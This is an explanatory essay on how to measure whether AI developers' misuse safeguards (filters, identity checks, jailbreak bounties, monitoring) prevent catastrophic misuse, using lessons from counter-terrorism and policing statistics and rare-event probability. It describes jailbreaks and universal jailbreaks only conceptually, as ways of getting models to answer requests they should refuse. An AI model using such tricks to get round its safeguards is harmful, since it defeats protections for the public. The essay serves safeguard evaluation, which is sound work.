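# Measuring whether AI misuse safeguards work when catastrophic misuse is very rare

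## What safeguards are meant to prevent, and what could be measured

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers use to stop people from doing harm with their models. General-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Knowledge that helps a chemistry student or a network administrator can also help someone who wants to make a nerve agent or break into a power company. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, filter others, check who their users are and ban accounts. They also publish figures about this work, but it is harder to say how much of it prevents the gravest harms, mostly because those harms are so rare that there are almost no cases to count.

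### Types of safeguard

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, divides safeguards into system, access and maintenance safeguards. System safeguards apply to people who already have access to the model. For example, a filter might check each request and answer and block those that would help someone build a weapon. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model, for instance through an identity check that makes it hard for a banned user to open a new account. Maintenance safeguards keep the filters and checks effective as attackers learn to get around them. For example, a developer might pay a reward to anyone who reports a weakness, and then fix it.

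In practice the types overlap. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose filter logs every request it blocks. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities if the log is bad enough. The developer also collects jailbreaks and retrains the model and its filters on them every 24 hours. Jailbreaks are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because one reusable trick gets answers to a whole range of forbidden questions.

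Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes safeguards against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company runs fast filters during conversations and more powerful ones afterwards to find jailbreaks that got through. It offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, pays contractors to watch black markets for others, and expects that it can often adjust the filters within one to ten days. Access checks also let Anthropic relax safeguards for legitimate users. Some customers with a legitimate need get a model without the real-time filters after staff vet them by hand, and computer security professionals who pass a verification programme meet fewer blocks.

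Measuring whether safeguards work requires first defining what they should prevent. The AI Security Institute advises developers to begin by rewriting their usage rules as requirements. For example, the rule "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so. Unlike the rule, which a company meets by publishing it, the requirement is a claim about what the safeguards achieve and could turn out to be false. The Institute also wants the requirement to name the attackers it covers. This matters because a safeguard that stops a novice with less than $30,000 to spend, the attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example, might barely slow down an intelligence service.

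### What counts as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (2025), applies to developers of the largest models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Californian law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

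The Act also covers harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It excludes harm from information available in much the same form outside an AI model. The cyberattack clause seems not to cover a gang that steers a model step by step through a computer intrusion causing a billion dollars in damage, because humans supervised the attack, although most people would call that catastrophic misuse.

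The figures are therefore more useful than the list of pathways for judging safeguards. The target event, which the safeguard exists to prevent, is an act of misuse on roughly that scale. The cut-off is a convention, and an attack that kills 40 people is no different in kind from one that kills 60. Both are hard to measure because they are very rare.

Fraud involving AI, unlike catastrophic misuse, is common enough to count. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints of internet crime in the United States, lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. It was the first year for which the bureau published such a figure, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The scammers used cloned voices, invented social media profiles, forged identity documents and fake videos of public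 figures or relatives.

The yearly total is just under a billion dollars, but the Californian definition of a catastrophe applies to single incidents, so the total could triple and still not include a catastrophic event. The number of complaints is more important for measurement. At around sixty complaints a day, an analyst could plausibly notice a change within weeks, whereas daily counts of the target event would all be zero.

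SB 53's reporting system will add little to that column. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Of the incidents on the Act's list, the one that fits misuse by an ordinary user is harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised, so a plot that a filter stopped halfway does not qualify.

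### Output, outcome and impact

Counter-terrorism researchers have faced this difficulty for decades, and some of their vocabulary carries over well. *Dealing with uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) reviewed research on whether counter-terrorism measures work and found scholars contradicting each other about the same measure in the same country. Much of the disagreement came from how they defined success. Some would call drone strikes a success because they had killed many militants, while others would call them a failure because they had helped militant groups recruit. To clarify this, van Um and Pisoiu borrowed a scheme from political science that separates output, outcome and impact, and illustrated it with a law for freezing terrorist assets.

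Output is the measure itself, which here is parliament passing the law. It covers only what officials do, not the effect on terrorists. Outcome is the measure's direct, measurable effect. Banks freeze the assets, and over a longer period the group runs short of money. Whether it runs short depends on the group as well as on the officials, since the group may find another way to move its funds. Impact is the measure's ultimate purpose, which is that the group carries out fewer attacks or stops altogether.

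Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Van Um and Pisoiu cite work by Michael Brzoska, who found no sound empirical basis for the assumption that restricting terrorists' finances reduces the number or intensity of their attacks. The targeted killing of a commander counts as an outcome, but the group may replace him within the month, and anger at the killing may bring in recruits and lead to more attacks than before. Arrests are also outcomes, which is one reason they are a poor measure of safety.

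An AI safeguard has a matching ladder.

| Level | Freezing terrorist assets | Filter on an AI model | Whose conduct decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Parliament passes the law | The developer installs the filter | The protecting body's |
| Outcome | Banks freeze the assets; the group runs short of money | The filter blocks a dangerous request; the person goes without the help | The protecting body's and the attacker's |
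| Impact | The group attacks less, or stops | An attack that would have happened does not | The attacker's |

The most basic measurement, whether a safeguard is in place, is easy to make. A developer knows whether it has installed a filter, and an outside auditor could confirm it in an afternoon. But a safeguard can be in place without reducing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about monitoring, which mainly supports detection and escalation. Monitoring reduces risk only when an alert reliably leads someone to intervene in time, by reviewing the case or cutting off access.

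Developers can easily count blocked requests, but the count includes harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, sometimes by design. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for its Claude Fable 5 model than for its other models, accepting that the filter would block more innocent requests in return for more confidence about blocking harmful ones. A wider margin raises the number of blocked requests even if the number of people planning an attack has not changed.

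The second half of the outcome is whether the person goes without the help. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared companies' safeguards and found that they varied greatly by company and type of risk, with some models hardened and others open to quick, cheap jailbreaks. Someone refused by one model could therefore turn to another. Counter-terrorism researchers call this substitution or displacement. Van Um and Pisoiu give the example of airport metal detectors, which reduced hijackings in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but later work by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that terrorists had switched to other methods and targets. Counting only hijackings would have overstated the detectors' benefit. A developer that looks only at its own logs has a similar problem, made worse because it cannot see what its rivals' models answer.

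The strongest claim, that a filter prevented an attack, requires showing that the person intended to carry one out, would have succeeded with the model's help, and did not succeed by other means. A blocked request is weak evidence of intent and very little evidence of the other two. Most people who ask a model about pathogens are studying, worried or curious, and many of the few others would presumably have failed in the laboratory anyway.

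### The attribution problem

Even if attacks were common enough to count, and the count fell after a developer introduced a new safeguard, it would still be unclear what caused the fall. Van Um and Pisoiu call this the attribution problem, meaning the difficulty of telling whether an effect comes from the measure under study, another measure, or something unrelated to policy.

Before-and-after comparisons are especially likely to credit a policy with changes that had other causes. One study in the review compared the level, failure rate and sophistication of terrorist attacks in Afghanistan before and after targeted killings, but did not account for other policies in force at the time. Israel has used roadblocks, raids and a separation wall all at once, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish. Violence can also fall for reasons unrelated to policy. A group may be fighting internally,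 or it may be saving its resources for a larger attack, in which case the lull could be mistaken for a reduced threat.

Researchers have tried several ways to isolate the effect of a counter-terrorism measure. Some add control variables. Gary LaFree and colleagues, for example, allowed for Loyalist violence and events such as Bloody Sunday when they studied whether British interventions had reduced Republican attacks in Northern Ireland. This helps, but some circumstance is always overlooked. Others estimate what would have happened without the measure, which requires contestable assumptions about how rationally terrorists behave. A third approach, from Teun van Dongen, breaks a measure into steps and tests the causal link between each step and the next. Van Um and Pisoiu find this approach promising but complicated, and open to subjective judgement, because there is no accepted standard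 for how the links fit together. They conclude that claims about what works in counter-terrorism can at present be no more than plausible.

AI safeguards have all of these problems. Anthropic introduced its filters as part of a package with offline monitoring, a bounty and contractors on the black markets, so even a clear fall in attacks would not show which measure caused it. Changes to other companies' models and the work of police and intelligence services could also affect the number of attacks. Rarity adds a difficulty that the Afghan study did not have. If a developer installs a filter in March and no AI-assisted biological attack follows that year, a before-and-after comparison only compares zero with zero, and even a long run of such years would be little evidence that the filter worked.

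Anthropic concedes in its report that the risk of AI helping individuals to build such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It therefore aimed to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. This is the middle rung of the ladder, which Anthropic chose because it had no way to measure the top one. Anterola and colleagues tried to express companies' danger thresholds as expected harm per year, but for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists limited evidence about how safeguards perform in real use as a key challenge for policymakers, and adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

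Some things can still be measured. For example, a tester can attack a filter and record how long it holds. Van Dongen's link-by-link method suggests why this may be worth doing even if the final event never happens, provided that somebody can also show how the tested link relates to the attack itself. Each such quantity is a substitute measure, which stands in for an event too rare to count. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats the practical problem as one of choosing metrics and setting thresholds for them. A more basic problem is working out which steps toward a catastrophe can be measured when the catastrophe itself almost never happens.

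## Why arrest and clearance figures mislead in counter-terrorism

Police forces have measured their own success in the same way for decades, and it would be convenient if the method worked for terrorism too. The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by arresting and charging someone:

clearance rate = crimes cleared ÷ crimes reported

Baughman (2020), in *How Effective Are Police?*, calls the clearance rate the most commonly used measure of police effectiveness and sets out the FBI's rules for when a crime counts as cleared. To clear a crime by arrest, police must arrest at least one person, charge that person and hand the case over for prosecution. They can also clear a crime by "exceptional means" if they have identified and located the offender and have enough evidence for a charge, but something outside their control prevents the arrest, such as the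 offender's death or a foreign country's refusal to extradite.

The fraction works tolerably well for burglary. Victims notice a burglary and have reasons to report it, so the denominator is a rough count of the burglaries that took place, though many victims never call the police. When Baughman allows for unreported crimes and requires a conviction as well as an arrest, 97% of burglars get away with it. But researchers can at least correct for unreported burglaries by asking a sample of households whether anyone has burgled them.

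Counter-terrorism officers are supposed to stop attacks before they happen, but the attacks they prevent are never reported, so they don't count towards the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. Suppose that ten groups plan bombings in each of two countries. Police in the first country break up nine of the plots without recording a crime, and the tenth group sets off its bomb and escapes. Police in the second country prevent none of the bombings but catch the bombers in eight of the ten cases. The clearance rate for bombings is 0% in the first country and 80% in the second. If the first country recorded each broken-up plot as a conspiracy, its clearance rate for conspiracies and bombings together would be 90%, although nobody there would be any safer.

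Police who identify a suicide bomber after the attack could record the case as cleared, because the offender's death is one of the standard grounds for clearance by exceptional means. A year in which the only attack was a suicide bombing that killed fifty people could therefore have a clearance rate of 100%.

Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues (2023) nonetheless tried to calculate a similar rate for terrorism. In *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*, they divided terrorism arrests by terrorist attacks in each of 28 European Union member states over 16 years. Their figures come from Europol, the EU's police agency, which counts foiled plots as attacks, so the denominator includes at least some prevented attacks.

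Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, reanalysed the data and found that the arrest rate (arrests divided by attacks) rarely falls between 0 and 100%. In 72% of cases, each covering one country in one year, there were no attacks, so calculating the rate meant dividing by zero. In 85% of the rest, the rate was above 100%. Belgium, for example, had 166 arrests per attack in 2018, a rate of 16,600%.

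Part of the reason is that several people can take part in one attack, and police may catch them years later. Fitzgerald also found arrests in 134 of the 301 cases with no attacks, and attributes this to timing too. Timing probably explains some of these cases, but many terrorism offences, such as supporting a banned group or collecting material that would be useful to a terrorist, do not involve an attack.

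### How police can raise the rate without solving crimes

Even for ordinary crime, the clearance rate depends heavily on how police count. In 2016 the New Orleans police reported clearing 41% of murders, but they had cleared only 52 of that year's 174, or 29.9%. Baughman attributes the difference to a local rule that let police count a murder twice, once when they obtained a warrant and again when they made the arrest the following year. Errors can also make the reported rate too low. For 2012 the department reported a rate of 15% to the FBI, while its internal records showed a rate above 45%.

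Clearing cases by exceptional means, which requires no arrest, gives police more room to inflate their clearance rates. Baltimore County's police reported clearing 70% of rape cases in 2016 but made arrests in about 30%. ProPublica requested records from 103 American police agencies, and nearly half of those that provided them had cleared more rapes by exceptional means than by arrest that year. More than 60% of agencies used a reporting system that does not separate the two, so their published clearance rates would not have shown this.

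Police can also shrink the denominator of a clearance rate by recording serious crimes as lesser ones. Los Angeles police recorded nearly 14,000 aggravated assaults as lesser offences between 2005 and autumn 2012, which lowered the serious assault rate by 16%. If most of the downgraded cases were unsolved, this would also have raised the clearance rate for serious assault.

The worst of Baughman's examples is Biscayne Park, a small municipality near Miami. Under one police chief, officers there cleared 29 of 30 burglary cases. In the year after he left, they cleared none of 19. Officers admitted charging people at random to improve the figures, and commanders had allegedly told them to pin open cases on Black people. As far as anyone knows, the actual burglars stayed free despite the nearly perfect clearance rate.

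### Five objections to counting arrests

Governments that cannot calculate a sensible clearance rate for terrorism often publish only the numerator, which is an activity count, a tally of what the protecting body did. In 2006, the US government cited the arrests of al-Qaeda leaders as a sign of progress in the War on Terror. Van Dongen (2015), in *The science of fighting terrorism*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, accepts that any arrest is a kind of success, because the state has enforced its rules, but warns against concluding much more from it.

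People often conflate five separate objections to using arrests as a measure of safety. Only one, that there are too few attacks to count, is about rarity. The other four would still apply if attacks happened every week, and most of them also arise in policing burglary.

In most countries there are too few attacks to show whether arrests reduce them. Nine of the 28 countries in the European data, including Croatia, Estonia and Slovakia, had no terrorist attacks in the whole period. An Estonian minister who doubled the number of terrorism arrests could not point to a fall in attacks, because there were none to begin with. (A long run of empty years does put a weak upper limit on the risk.)

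An arrest total does not show what share of the people planning attacks were caught, because nobody has a list of all of them. CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats, gives the example of a government that announces how many people it has stopped from travelling to fight in foreign wars but not how many got through. If it stopped 150, that could be 150 out of 160 or 150 out of 5,000. More attacks would not solve this problem. Burglary is common, but the police do not know how many burglaries a patrol car deters either.

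Arrest counts also change for several reasons at once. Van Dongen points out that they may rise because police are putting more pressure on terrorists, which reflects how police use their resources, not what they achieve. They may also rise because there are more terrorists, in which case a record year for arrests is bad news. A change in the law can have a bigger effect than either, as it did in Great Britain in 2025. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) reports that terrorism-related arrests there rose from 250 in 2024 to 3,034 in 2025, an increase of 1,114%.

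Police made 2,779 of those arrests on suspicion of supporting Palestine Action, a direct-action group that the government had banned under terrorism law on 5 July. The average age of these people was 59, against 31 for everyone else arrested. Without them there were 255 arrests, 2% more than the year before, so a historian who had only the total might wrongly conclude that Britain had faced a wave of terrorism. By the time the Home Office published the figures, prosecutors had charged 74 of those 255 people, 12 of them with preparing terrorist acts. Those 12 people, about one 250th of the total, are probably the closest to what most people imagine when they hear about terrorism arrests.

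Both sides of the argument over the ban have quoted these figures accurately. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released* leads with 255 arrests for the year and mentions the other 2,779 separately. The civil liberties group Liberty (2026) led with the larger number, noting that nearly half of all terrorism arrests since the attacks of 11 September 2001 had come in the past year. It took this as a sign that the legal definition of terrorism is too wide. Neither side treats the rise in arrests as evidence that attacks have become more or less likely.

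Arrest figures can also mislead because arrests change the group that police are trying to weaken. Al-Qaeda had recruits eager to replace the people it lost, so van Dongen reads a steady stream of arrests as possible evidence of its resilience. Anger at the state's treatment of friends and relatives, including waves of arrests, was a strong motive for joining the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group in the Northern Ireland conflict. When police remove a group's leaders, their successors may order a spectacular attack to establish themselves.

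The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism*, a 2007 briefing for members of the US Congress, raises a similar doubt about the Bush administration's claim to have killed or captured more than two thirds of al-Qaeda's top leaders. A group that suffers such losses may grow and decentralise, as drug cartels have done, and become harder to fight.

Finally, an activity count tends to rise once it becomes a target, whether or not anyone is safer. Biscayne Park is an extreme case, but the pressure to produce a number is often legal. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires American federal agencies to set goals and measure their progress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not exempt counter-terrorism. An agency under that law needs something it can count every year, and its own activity is much easier to count than attacks that did not happen.

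### The FBI's terrorism "disruptions"

The FBI's solution was to count "disruptions". The Intercept, an American news site, found in the bureau's financial statement that it had reported 440 terrorism disruptions in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2015, up from 214 the year before and about three and a half times its target of 125. The FBI spent $5.3 billion, or 54% of its budget, on fighting terrorism that year.

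Other counts for roughly the same period were far lower. The Washington Post counted about 60 terrorism-related arrests in 2015. A George Washington University study found 71 arrests related to Islamic State between March 2014 and the end of 2015. Many of the people arrested were trying to go abroad or help others go, and many more were planning attacks that The Intercept describes as essentially imaginary, often with encouragement from an FBI informant. A Department of Homeland Security document covering the 21 months to September 2015 listed only one real attack foiled on American soil. Local police stopped the would-be attackers, who had gone to shoot people at a cartoon-drawing event in Garland, Texas.

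The definition is loose enough to allow a gap this wide. A disruption meant "interrupting or inhibiting a threat actor" from engaging in criminal or national security activity. Arrests, asset seizures and anything that impaired key people's operational capabilities all counted, and the Justice Department said the list was not complete. It also said it could publish only a total because the FBI's priorities are classified, so nobody outside the government could check what any of the 440 disruptions had been. The FBI did not answer The Intercept's questions about what qualified or how it set the target.

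Former FBI agents offered two explanations. Coleen Rowley said that agents build careers on statistics and that the bureau uses them to justify its budget. Michael German thought that a numerical target gave agents a reason to create cases where there was no real threat. Their accounts imply that the number was inflated. David Gomez believed instead that the FBI had moved from watching suspects for long periods to disrupting them in any way it could. An internal document from 2009 already allowed field offices to end an investigation with "disruption strategies", which included interviews as well as arrests. If Gomez was right, the number may be accurate and the FBI did interfere with hundreds of people, mostly without charging them, but the number doesn't show how many of them were dangerous.

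The Intercept's account doesn't prove that anyone padded this figure, but the Justice Department's earlier record is a reason for suspicion. In 2007 its inspector general found that the whole department had kept poor terrorism statistics, and that the FBI had included marriage fraud and immigration cases in its own. In 2013 the inspector general found that the office overseeing federal prosecutors had significantly overstated the number of terrorism convictions. It had counted drug and money-laundering cases, and even defendants whose charges the courts had dismissed. The department made these errors even though the counts were much more clearly defined than "disruption", since a court record shows whether someone was convicted and of what.

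The target would have been a bad idea even if every disruption had been genuine. The department admitted that the FBI couldn't control the number of potential plots, but still expected it to meet its targets for 2015 and 2016. If far fewer people had planned attacks in 2015, the FBI would have had fewer plots to disrupt and might have missed its target in a safer year.

### Counting attacks instead

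Van Dongen also has doubts about counting attacks or victims instead of measuring police activity. After police arrested Mickey McKevitt, the leader of the Real IRA, the group went on the offensive, apparently to show that it was not finished. The number of attacks that followed would make the arrest look like a failure, although the attacks may have been a symptom of the group's decline.

Casualty figures can be just as misleading. Three of the Provisional IRA's deadliest bombings, at La Mon, Enniskillen and the Shankill Road, killed more people than intended because the operations were botched. In the first two the bombers failed to give a warning in time, and on the Shankill Road the bomb exploded early. The extra deaths had little to do with how well British counter-terrorism was working. Attackers who can no longer reach well-guarded targets may also turn to schools and markets, so deaths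 can rise as the group gets weaker.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a fall in attacks may only be a lull before a larger one. This matters most for catastrophic attacks, because a drop in the small attacks that are common enough to count would then falsely reassure people about the large one.

Van Dongen finds problems with several other candidate measures. Public support for the government often rises after a brutal attack, so by this measure a policy would look better the day after a bombing than the day before. Economic growth barely responds to terrorism, and even the attacks of September 2001 were too small and localised to seriously damage an economy the size of America's. The end of a terrorist group is a clear success, but measuring only that ignores any earlier progress, and some groups dissolve because their members are tired or disillusioned.

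A single indicator can also hide two effects that cancel out. If one measure prevents ten attacks a year and another provokes ten, the total does not change, so the government cannot tell that it should keep the first and drop the second.

These examples are stronger evidence that one year's figures can mislead than that attack counts are worthless. The Real IRA's offensive is a good reason not to judge an arrest by the following six months, but a twenty-year fall in attacks would be harder to dismiss. Arrest counts are less informative, because even a steady twenty-year trend could mean either success or failure.

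### When arrests are good evidence

Van Dongen allows one exception. Arrests alone can show that the security forces are succeeding against a declining organisation of known size with little or no outside support. The example is Action Directe, an isolated far-left group in France in the 1980s that could not replace the members it lost. If police arrest twelve of the thirty members of a group like this, eighteen are left.

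The exception is narrow because each of its conditions is needed to answer one of the objections above. Knowing the group's size supplies the missing denominator, and the group's isolation rules out replacement and recruitment. Few modern cases come close to meeting these conditions. According to The Intercept, most of the FBI's terrorism suspects in 2015 were lone individuals or members of small groups. There is no list of people who might one day act alone.

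A more general defence of arrest figures is that arrests seem to deter terrorism in some places. Le Vine and Salert (1996) studied the Palestine Liberation Organization's attacks outside Israel in years when authorities arrested between 11 and 17 of its members. The number of later attacks fell slightly when there were more arrests per attack. Kaplan and colleagues (2006) found that more arrests made suicide bombings in Israel less likely, and Hussain's 2010 doctoral thesis, which used official arrest data, found that arrests deterred terrorism in Pakistan.

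The evidence is limited. There are so few arrests a year that one or two cases could noticeably change Le Vine and Salert's result, and the first two studies relied on public sources and covered only one kind of attack each. But arresting people who are about to bomb something presumably prevents some bombings and probably deters some other people.

Even a much stronger finding that arrests reduce terrorism on average would not make the number of arrests a good measure of safety. Arrests may rise because more people are planning attacks, or because police have started arresting people who pose no threat. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this year's total about whether the country is safer than last year.

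### Whether newer evaluations have changed the picture

The alternative to activity counts is to evaluate counter-terrorism measures with comparison groups or long series of data, but very few people had done so by the mid-2000s. In their 2006 Campbell systematic review, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found more than 20,000 studies on terrorism, of which only seven contained even moderately rigorous evaluations of counter-terrorism programmes. Some of the measures in those seven had not worked, and some appeared to have made terrorism more likely. Van Dongen cited the review nine years later and thought little had changed.

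There is more research now. A later survey, *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, found 70 studies, 58 of them about policing. It covers different ground from the Campbell review, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Only 14 of the 70 studies measured terrorist incidents, and only one looked at whether attacks had spread or moved elsewhere. Many of the others measured how well investigations worked or how well agencies cooperated, which are closer to outputs than to a reduction in attacks.

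In the most ambitious new study, which was European, Wolfowicz and colleagues concluded that a higher probability of arrest and conviction was associated with less terrorism. This would have been the best evidence yet that arrests work across many countries, but when Fitzgerald tried to reproduce the result, the estimated effects were at least 77.7% smaller than the published ones.

The variable meant to record how much terrorism each country had was also wrong. It took 292 different values where the true number of attacks was zero, and across the whole dataset it was slightly lower where there was more terrorism. The paper also filled in missing data without disclosing it. For example, it recorded a conviction rate of zero for countries that had issued no terrorism verdicts in a given year, although no rate can be calculated without verdicts. Fitzgerald estimates that without these additions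 the paper had at most 180 usable observations, instead of the 420 it reported. A corrected analysis, which also adjusted for testing four effects at once, found no statistically significant effect of arrests, charges, convictions or sentence length.

Arrests may still deter terrorism. With attacks so rare and so much data missing, a real effect of moderate size could easily have gone unnoticed. But the study no longer supports the claim in its title. Jack Fitzgerald's author page on RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists a version of the critique in the February 2026 issue of *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original.

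Other recent work is more cautious. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compares several settings and suggests that findings about arrests in one place may not apply in another. If so, Le Vine and Salert's result for the PLO is weak evidence about lone attackers in Texas. CREST concluded in 2025 that the field still does not understand what works.

The strongest positive result since 2015 comes from Israel. *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* used monthly data from 2009 to 2023 and found that imprisoning offenders consistently reduced terrorism. Injuring attackers also seemed to reduce it, but "neutralization", which presumably means killing them, had no significant effect. Researchers can separate these effects only where attacks are frequent enough to vary from month to month.

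## What years without a catastrophe can and cannot show

Many years without a catastrophe limit how high the risk can be, but less tightly than most people would expect. Suppose a developer has run its safeguards for ten years and nobody has used its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer might reasonably cite this record as evidence that the safeguards work, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same record would have been without them.

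### The rule of three

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per year. Divide a period of T years into n very short slices. Each slice contains an event with probability λT/n, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

P(no events in T years) = e^(−λT)

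where e is about 2.718. If catastrophes happen once every 20 years on average, λ is 0.05, and the chance of a decade without one is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

The same formula turns a quiet record into an upper limit on the rate. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced such a quiet record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. So

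upper limit on λ ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate as high as one a year, and ten years with a rate as high as three per decade. Ruling out a rate above one every 20 years would take 60 years without a catastrophe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the public has had chatbots of this kind for about four years. Even if none of those years contained a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months.

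The four years without a catastrophe can't alone rule out a rate that high. Few people think the rate is that high, but they doubt it for other reasons, such as how hard it is to make a biological weapon.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a rate above the 95% upper limit would have produced such a clean record at most 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the true rate is below the limit, because calculating that probability also requires a judgment about how plausible different rates seemed before the record began.

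### Whether the safeguard deserves the credit

A developer wants to show that its safeguard lowered the rate of catastrophes, which is harder than showing that the rate is low. Suppose catastrophes would happen on average once every 20 years without the safeguard and once every 40 years with it. The probability of no catastrophe in ten years is then e^(−0.5) = 0.61 without the safeguard and e^(−0.25) = 0.78 with it.

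The quiet decade is 1.28 times as probable if the safeguard works as if it does nothing. This likelihood ratio is the second number divided by the first. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the safeguard works at 56%.

After T years without a catastrophe, the ratio is e^(0.025T). A ratio of 20 would raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 95%, and reaching it requires ln 20 ÷ 0.025, or about 120 years without a catastrophe.

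| Quiet years | 95% upper limit on the rate | Likelihood ratio if the safeguard halves the risk | Likelihood ratio if it removes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 a year | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1 every 3.3 years | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 1 every 6.7 years | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 1 every 20 years | 4.5 | 20 |
| 120 | 1 every 40 years | 20 | 403 |

Even with a perfect safeguard, it would take 60 years without a catastrophe to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. With a safeguard that halves the risk, it would take 120 such years, but an average of three catastrophes would still happen in that time. The developer would therefore have only a 5% chance of getting the record it needed. Each catastrophe would also halve the likelihood ratio, and it would take about 28 more years without one to make up for it.

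### When the threat changes

All of this assumes a constant rate. If the rate changes from year to year, a record without a catastrophe still limits the sum of the yearly rates to less than about 3, but it limits this year's rate much less tightly.

Suppose the rate doubles every year because new models give attackers more help. If this year's rate is r, last year's was r/2 and the rate the year before that was r/4. The total over all years never exceeds 2r, so r could be as high as 1.5 a year however long the quiet record is. With a constant rate, ten quiet years would have brought the limit down to 0.3. The doubling is only an illustration, but a new model can plausibly change what attackers can do within a few months, and quiet years before a model existed are weak evidence about the risk from it.

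The rate of catastrophes also depends on how many people try to cause one. If there are *a* serious attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *s*, the yearly rate is *a* × *s*. Ten years without a catastrophe limit that rate to 0.3. If one capable group tries every year, its chance of success could still be 30%. If one tries every five years on average, there is a 14% chance that none tries in a given decade, and the safeguard would then have a perfect record even if every attempt were certain to succeed.

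Engineers who assess automatic braking have a similar difficulty. A safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't necessarily show that it needed to brake, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Engineers can at least use the car's logs to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked. A developer can't do the same for a blocked request, because most of what would have happened next depended on the user.

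Experience in counter-terrorism suggests that better prevention may not solve this problem. In *Six reasons why stopping terrorism is so challenging*, LaFree points out that as police in the United States and Western Europe foil more plots, policymakers learn less about how serious the threats were, because the attackers never get far enough to show what they could have done.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. Al-Qaeda rammed a boat full of explosives into the American destroyer *Cole* in October 2000, and Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* notes that this was a second try. The failed first try added nothing to the record of successful attacks on warships, but the people planning the second presumably learned from it. The book describes the overall jihadist threat as a series of setbacks that the movement later reversed.

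A universal jailbreak could violate the independence assumption more severely. Once someone publishes it, many attackers can use it in the same week. Several attacks might then occur close together after years without any, an outcome to which the Poisson model would assign a very low probability.

### Attacks of very different sizes

Counting catastrophes gives an attack that kills 60 people the same weight as one that kills 60,000. This matters because death tolls from terrorist attacks vary widely. LaFree reports that only 17 of more than 156,000 attacks since 1970 killed over 300 people, while those of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000.

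In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether an attack as large as 11 September was an outlier. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the sizes fit a power law, in which the number of attacks that kill at least *x* people is roughly proportional to *x* to the power of −1.4. Attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore about 25 times as rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very large events are much less rare than under a bell curve.

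Clauset and Woodard removed the 11 September attack on New York from the data, drew thousands of random samples from what was left, and fitted a curve to each sample. They calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll they used for New York. Under the simplest version of the power law, a deadly attack has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being that large. With 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is about 30%. Other curves consistent with the data gave figures as low as 11%, and a version of the power law that allowed for more uncertainty gave 35%.

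So the 11 September attacks were not a statistical outlier. But the same numbers imply a 65–89% chance that forty years with this much terrorism would have passed without an attack on that scale. In that case, people would have faced the same danger and seen no sign of it in their record of large attacks. If they had estimated the danger by averaging past death tolls, their estimate would probably have been too low.

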